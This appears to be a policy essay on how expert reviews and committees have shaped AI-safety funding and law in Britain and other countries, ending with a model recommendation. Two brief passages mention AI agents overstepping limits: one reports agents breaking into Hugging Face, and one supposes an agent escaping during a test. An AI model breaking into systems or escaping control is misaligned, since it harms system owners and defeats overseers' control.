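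Researchers can write a review themselves, join its expert panel, send written evidence or appear as witnesses. The computer scientist Wendy Hall has done several of these. She co-wrote Britain's first AI review in 2017, and in April 2026 she and Neil Lawrence, another professor, gave evidence to the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). Seven months later the committee, by then renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, cited that session in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) to support the view that Britain could export services for checking AI systems.

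Written evidence is easier to submit, but reviewers are more likely to overlook it. Britain's 2025 defence review drew 8,000 responses and used 150 experts, according to HRFCA's two-page summary, *Strategic Defence Review 2025* (2025). Reading them all at ten minutes per response would take more than 1,300 hours, so the reviewers probably saw most of them only in summary. A researcher with one specific proposal has a better chance of getting it considered by serving as a witness or panel member.

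### Britain's first two reviews

In 2017 ministers asked Hall and Jérôme Pesenti, who ran an AI company, how Britain could grow its AI industry. They made 18 recommendations, which included adding at least 200 doctoral places, giving the Alan Turing Institute a national role in AI, and creating the AI Council. In April 2018 the government adopted most of them in an agreement with the industry worth up to £950 million. UKRI later funded 16 centres for about 1,000 doctoral students, and the AI Council began work in May 2019, 19 months after the review.

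Ministers had asked about growth, and nearly all the recommendations addressed it. The recommendation closest to protection was for the data protection regulator and the Turing to work out how organisations can explain decisions made with AI. It cost little and named the two bodies responsible, which published their guidance in 2020.

A House of Lords committee paid more attention to misuse in its April 2018 report. It wanted funders to refuse AI grants until applicants had explained how others might misuse their research and how they would prevent it. It also asked the Cabinet Office to include research on protecting datasets from sabotage in its cyber security plans. The committee gave neither proposal a budget or a deadline, and progress was slow. Four years later, the NCSC published principles for securing machine learning, which cover corrupted training data. In 2025, CETaS and Cardiff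 University were still asking universities to make security training a condition of grants.

The committee also asked the government to agree, within eight months, a definition of autonomous weapons closer to those of other countries. The Ministry of Defence's definition was so narrow that no existing system qualified, but the ministry refused to change it. Another Lords committee asked for a usable definition in 2023, and the government declined again. Even a precise recommendation that costs almost nothing can fail if the people who have to carry it out disagree with it.

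### Three lines of defence

The Integrated Review of March 2021, a government strategy for security, defence, development and foreign policy, promised a national resilience strategy by the end of that year. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted the resilience strategy to cover extreme risks, including AI. He argued in *Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach* (2021) that officials tended to prepare for the last disaster. They had added volcanic ash to the national risk assessment only in 2012, after Icelandic eruptions in 2010 and 2011. Before Covid-19, they had estimated in the assessment's public version that a new infectious disease might kill up to 100 people.

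Ord borrowed the "three lines of defence" model from finance, where those who take a risk manage it, a separate office checks their work, and independent auditors check both.

| Part | Who | Job | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First line | Eight units of two to six civil servants in existing departments | Manage particular risks, such as AI, biological and cyber threats | £2.08m |
| Second line | A chief risk officer and ten staff | Assign each risk to a minister and check departments' plans | £999,000 |
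| Third line | A National Extreme Risks Institute with 13 staff, legally independent of government | Audit the system and advise the chief risk officer | £1.02m |
| Starting fund | Controlled by the chief risk officer | Pay for the first changes | £4.14m |

Ord put the total at £8.26 million a year, slightly more than its parts add up to. The chief risk officer would report both to the Cabinet Secretary and to a committee chaired by the institute's head. Many companies have a similar arrangement so that a chief executive cannot silence the person who warns about risks.

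Ord supported the proposal by estimating that humanity has a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. He put the largest single risk, AI that does not share human goals, at one in ten. These are one person's rough estimates, but the case for spending £8.26 million doesn't depend on them. Covid-19 cost Britain far more than £100 billion. If the new system cut the yearly chance of even a £100 billion disaster by 0.01 percentage points, it would save £10 million a year on average.

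The £8.26 million would have paid mainly for officials and advisers. For AI, the starting fund included £570,000 for six experts to track technical progress and £1.62 million to bring specialists into government. Another £788,000 would have paid for an independent team to run cyber exercises on scenarios such as the loss of a major cloud provider. Ord recommended research on alignment, on reliability in unfamiliar conditions, on how models work inside, and on ways to verify that they are safe, but left the new units to cost this research and free computing for safety researchers. The proposal was a first step towards a research programme, which the £8.26 million would not have covered. Some of the staffing costs also look too low. The institute's AI expert would have earned £49,700, while AISI was advertising technical posts at up to £145,000 four years later.

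In June 2021 Ord wrote *Future Proof* with Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, presenting these and related ideas to politicians and officials. That December, a Lords committee on risk planning also called for a government chief risk officer.

The government did not appoint a chief risk officer of this kind or set up an independent institute. Its Resilience Framework, published a year late in December 2022, created a head of resilience inside the Cabinet Office. Officials also began to assess some risks over five years instead of two, which partly answered the complaint that they ignored slow or unlikely dangers. There was still no independent check, and in 2024 the public inquiry into Covid-19 recommended a statutory body to provide one.

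Ord's proposals for more technical capacity did better. In 2023 the government promised about £900 million for a supercomputer and a national AI research resource, and created the taskforce that became AISI. Ord had also suggested that the planned "UK ARPA" should fund AI safety research. It opened as ARIA, which now runs Safeguarded AI. All this happened after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had made AI a political priority, so it is hard to tell how much the 2021 proposals contributed, though they may have helped officials decide what to do once ministers wanted to act.

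### The Strategic Defence Review

Prime Minister Keir Starmer commissioned a defence review in July 2024 from three outsiders, led by the former NATO head George Robertson. They reported in June 2025, and the government accepted all 62 recommendations. One was to create UK Defence Innovation, which would find and buy commercial technology for the armed forces with a protected budget of £400 million a year. A separate research organisation would handle early-stage work and links with universities. techUK's *Defence Tech and the Strategic Defence Review* reports that both would help set targets for getting technology into use and report to the defence secretary every three months. The new system was due by December 2025, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Strategic Defence Review*.

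UK Defence Innovation opened on 1 July 2025, a month after the review, according to a statement in the UK Parliament's *Defence Reform* (2025). It had an owner, a budget, a deadline and ministers who had asked for the advice. But *Same, Same but Different?*, from the defence think tank RUSI, questioned whether the £400 million was new money.

A member of the review's team wrote in Chatham House's *I was part of the team behind the UK Strategic Defence Review* (2025) that the sentence summing up its vision had been easy enough to write. The plan to fund the rest of that vision took longer, arriving almost 13 months after the review. The Prime Minister's Office announced the overall sum in *£15 billion new funding boost to transform Armed Forces* (2026). Singsit's *UK unveils long-delayed defence plan with £5bn drone investment* (2026) reports that £5 billion of it will go to drones and autonomous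 systems over four years.

Narayan told Parliament that the same plan contained the £115 million for AI biosecurity and incident response, about 2% of the sum for drones. The government published the plan on 30 June 2026, so if the £115 million was in it from the start, ministers decided on that funding before that summer's most serious incidents.

### A promise that took two years to go nowhere

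In May 2024 the House of Commons science committee praised AISI but expressed "major concern" that it could not examine developers' future models, Research Professional News reported. In its reply, the government agreed that Britain needed an AI law and said it would give AISI a legal basis, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*.

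By January 2026 no bill had appeared, and a member of the House of Lords complained that the government had "stalled" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July, the science committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, asked whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Later in September, Narayan (2026) said only, in a letter to the chair of the business committee, that ministers were keeping all possible measures under consideration.

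The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee then held its own inquiry. Its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes the first day, 13 October. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained why they had left over safety, and the MPs put this evidence directly to representatives of four AI companies. Officials and AISI appeared after them. Putting the former employees' evidence to the companies was a good way to use outside experts, because the companies had to respond in public to specific claims.

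The resulting report, *Guardrails for growth*, came out on 18 November and identifies ten gaps in British law. Most concern regulation, but several affect defensive research directly. AISI has no legal right to examine models, and companies don't have to report incidents or have their safety claims independently verified. Without access to models and incident data, researchers cannot easily develop or test protections. Other gaps concern models that a company uses only internally, the release of open-weight models, and the power to stop a dangerous deployment.

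The committee wants the government to set out how existing and new laws would work together, including a duty on developers to prevent harm. The report's summary gives no cost or date for these measures. The government's formal response is due in mid-January 2027.

On 30 November Andy Burnham announced four principles for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to reach during Britain's G20 presidency. Under these principles, people should be able to control AI and intervene when it goes wrong, developers should report risks and incidents quickly, independent experts should check developers' work, and AI should serve the public. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, told him that the principles echoed the report. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes the transcript, in which Burnham credits AISI, the heads of AI companies and other leaders,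 but not the committee.

The committee's report came before the decision and partly matches it, but Burnham did not acknowledge any connection. The rise in reported AI-assisted attacks is at least as good an explanation. Burnham told MPs that the NCSC had received more reports of such attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

The legal gaps also remain. The Prime Minister's Office says that a bill already before Parliament will require essential services, data centres and certain IT suppliers to report serious attacks within 24 hours. That is useful, but the bill may not cover a developer whose agent escapes during a test. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights had called for a broader AI law and a single regulator in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). When several committees make overlapping proposals, ministers can welcome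 them all without choosing one.

### Two American reviews

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Its final report, published in March 2021, proposed protective measures including research on detecting and tracing AI-generated disinformation, teams to attack the government's own AI systems to find weaknesses, and better defence against biological threats that AI might worsen. The commission also recommended a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House, led by the vice president, to coordinate technology policy.

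The commission's most expensive research proposal was to double federal spending on non-military AI research every year, from $2 billion in 2022 to $32 billion in 2026. Congress never approved close to that amount, although a bipartisan group of senators endorsed the target in 2024. No president created the council the commission had proposed, either.

The commission had more success with the national research resource. Both it and Stanford recommended one in 2020, so neither deserves all the credit for what Congress did. The commission also gave legislators draft text they could put straight into a bill, which saved them work and made its proposals harder to misunderstand.

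The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is a strategy. The president had ordered it in January, and more than 10,000 people and organisations sent comments. Most of its roughly 90 actions concern faster innovation, data centres and exports, but some are clearly protective:

| Proposal | Lead organisations |
|---|---|
| Research on understanding models, controlling them and making them resist attack | DARPA, with CAISI (the American counterpart of AISI) and the National Science Foundation |
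| A centre where operators of critical infrastructure share information about AI security threats | Department of Homeland Security |
| Plans for responding to AI incidents | CAISI and the federal cyber security agency |
| Screening of orders for synthetic DNA | The White House science office and research funders |

The plan assigned responsibility for these proposals but gave them no budgets or deadlines. An agency can begin a new task with existing staff but can't run a large research programme with them alone. The administration had also just proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half, though Congress largely rejected the cut.

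CAISI quickly carried out one task the plan assigned it, evaluating Chinese models. By the end of September it had published tests of DeepSeek's models, covering security as well as performance. This work needed little new money and served the administration's aim of competing with China. Research that helps everyone, including China, does not serve that aim.

### Canada and Australia

Canada decided to fund protective research before it reviewed its AI strategy. The C$50 million for its AI safety institute was part of a C$2.4 billion package in April 2024, mostly for computing. In October 2025 the AI minister, Evan Solomon, gave a task force 30 days to gather ideas for a new strategy, with safety and security among its topics. More than 11,000 people and organisations responded. Critics thought the process was too short and organised their own consultation. Although 30 days is enough time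 to collect suggestions, it is too short to estimate the cost of a research programme or find users for its results.

Australia's ministers received conflicting advice. A Senate committee recommended a law for high-risk AI in November 2024. In August 2025, the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on the economy, recommended pausing plans for mandatory rules. The National AI Plan of December 2025 set those plans aside but included A$29.9 million for an AI safety institute. Campaigners such as Good Ancestors got the institute they wanted, but not the law. After 2021, Britain had similarly paid for more expertise without creating an independent check on ministers.

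### Protection, growth and military advantage

Most of these reviews combine proposals to protect people with proposals to help domestic companies or the armed forces. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* objects to this combination in the American commission's work. The commission warned that the United States would probably lose its lead to China within a decade unless it acted, and that delay would leave later generations to face the risk. The article argues that this view treats coming second as the main danger of AI. Companies can then claim that safety rules help a rival, and officials have less reason to ask whether the race itself is dangerous.

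The criticism is fair about the commission's emphasis, though its report did contain protective proposals. The criticism also applies to Britain, where Hall and Pesenti wrote about growth because ministers had asked about it, and where one defence plan now covers both drones and biosecurity. According to ITPro's *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’*, a Lords committee had the opposite worry in 2024, that attention to extreme risks was holding back Britain's AI ambitions.

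*Guardrails for growth* tries to bring the two aims together by arguing that people will not adopt AI they don't trust. It cites estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to the British economy. This argument is a weak basis for choosing research, though it may persuade a finance minister. Businesses sometimes adopt tools they distrust because competitors use them, and a stockpile of protective masks may do nothing for growth until an outbreak begins.

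Reviewers can separate the aims by asking whether a project would still be worth funding if every other country had the same results. A system that detects outbreaks early would be worth even more, because another country might stop a disease before it spread. Repairs to open-source software would also keep their value. A faster attack drone would lose much of its value if an enemy had one, and a subsidy meant to put British firms ahead would fail if foreign firms caught up. Some projects serve more than one aim, such as a secure AI model for both hospitals and the army. Reviewers can still recommend these, but they should state how much of the money is for each purpose.

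### Why ministers adopted some proposals and ignored others

The table compares seven proposals. The fifth column shows whether the people who would have to act on each proposal had asked for the review. "Crisis" means a recent crisis relevant to the proposal.

| Proposal | Named owner | Costed first step | Crisis | Requested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Council, 2017 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Adopted in 2019 |
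| New definition of autonomous weapons, 2018 | Yes | Almost free | No | No | Rejected |
| Chief risk officer and institute, 2021 | Yes | Yes | Covid-19 | No | Not adopted |
| Computing for safety research, 2021 | Yes | No | No | No | Partly, from 2023 |
| $32 billion a year for American research, 2021 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Not adopted |
| Legal basis for AISI, after a 2024 inquiry | Yes | No | No | No | Accepted but not delivered |
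| UK Defence Innovation, 2025 | Yes | Yes | War in Ukraine | Yes | Adopted within a month |

These cases show that naming an owner isn't enough, but because every proposal had one, we can't tell from them whether it makes a difference. Both of Ord's proposals in the table also depended on officials whose posts the government had not yet created, which is weaker than giving the job to someone already in post.

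Costing the first step did not reliably help a proposal either. Ord's proposal failed even though he had worked out salaries to the pound, while the proposal for computing partly succeeded without any costs. Costs probably matter more once a minister is interested, because the Treasury will then ask for them.

The effect of a crisis is also unclear. Covid-19 was highly relevant to Ord's proposal, but ministers still rejected its central parts. They may have been too busy with the pandemic to reorganise. ChatGPT's release and the incidents of 2026 came before much larger commitments. *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (Ingham, 2026) describes one of them, the October 2026 package, which included £165 million for biosecurity. A crisis seems to create demand for a response without determining which one ministers choose.

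Both of the fully adopted proposals came from reviews that the people in charge had requested, which is the clearest pattern among the seven. If requests made no difference, both adoptions would still fall among the three requested proposals one time in seven, which is far too likely for the pattern to count as proof. The pattern is weaker still if the partial success of the computing proposal counts as an adoption. These seven are also among the better-known of hundreds of proposals, and patterns are easy to find after looking at the outcomes.

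Another possible explanation is that ministers prefer proposals that give them more capacity over proposals that limit their freedom. They funded computing, experts and safety institutes, but not a risk officer who could hold ministers to account or a law that would constrain AI companies. The officer might also have fit awkwardly with the British constitution, under which ministers answer to Parliament. Researchers could test these explanations better by taking every recommendation from several reviews, having people who don't know the outcomes record each one's features, and checking what had happened after three years.

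Until someone does this, reviewers can give each recommendation an owner, a cost and a deadline. These details take little effort to add and make failure easier to see, though they don't guarantee success. Reviewers should also talk to the relevant minister before they publish. Ministers are more likely to carry out a recommendation they helped to shape, but reviewers who depend on a minister's approval may leave out the proposals the minister most needs to hear.

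### A model recommendation

A review in a country like Britain could adopt the following text. The sums are illustrative, and an explanation follows each clause.

1. *The minister for AI will appoint a head of defensive research by 1 April 2027. The head will answer to the minister for spending, but may publish findings without the minister's approval.*

One existing minister is responsible for one task, with a deadline. The right to publish provides some of the independence that Ord wanted without asking an official to hold ministers to account. Findings that would help an attacker need the usual security checks.

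2. *The head will fund research that helps people prevent, detect, withstand or recover from harm done with or by AI systems. Projects whose main benefit is commercial growth or military advantage must seek money elsewhere.*

This stops other aims from using up the budget. A useful product may still make money, but reviewers should ask whether the work would be worth funding if other countries had it too.

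3. *The first year of projects will cost £8 million: £6 million for ten projects, £1 million for staff and an outside panel, and £1 million for measuring results.*

The total is close to Ord's, but three quarters of it pays for research. Each project gets £600,000, which can support a small team for a year. Measurement has a separate budget, so a project that runs late can't spend that money.

4. *No project will start until a hospital, utility, software maintainer or other user has agreed to test the result.*

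A named user makes the project less likely to end with a demonstration nobody needs. The clause excludes most basic alignment research, which has no immediate user and needs longer grants from a research council or AISI.

5. *A panel of scientists and users will publish advice twice a year. The minister will reply within two months and give reasons for rejecting any of it.*

The AI Council could advise ministers, but ministers had no duty to respond. The British government already has a two-month deadline for answering a select committee. Users belong on the panel because they know which tools their staff could run.

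6. *By 31 December 2028 an outside evaluator will report whether the projects improved defenders' performance. Within two months the minister will close the programme, continue it or expand it to £25 million a year, and explain the choice to Parliament.*

If the projects start by October 2027, each will have a full year before the evaluator finishes. The minister has to decide, so the programme can't lapse just because nobody renewed it. The Treasury should set aside another £500,000 to keep the staff for six months after the projects end, or the best of them may leave before the decision.

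7. *A minister who misses any of these dates will explain the delay to the responsible select committee within 14 days and set a new date.*

The promise to give AISI a legal basis had no date that MPs could enforce, so ministers could delay it without formally breaking it. The committee can use this clause to decide when to call the minister in and what to ask, but the clause cannot force the minister to act.
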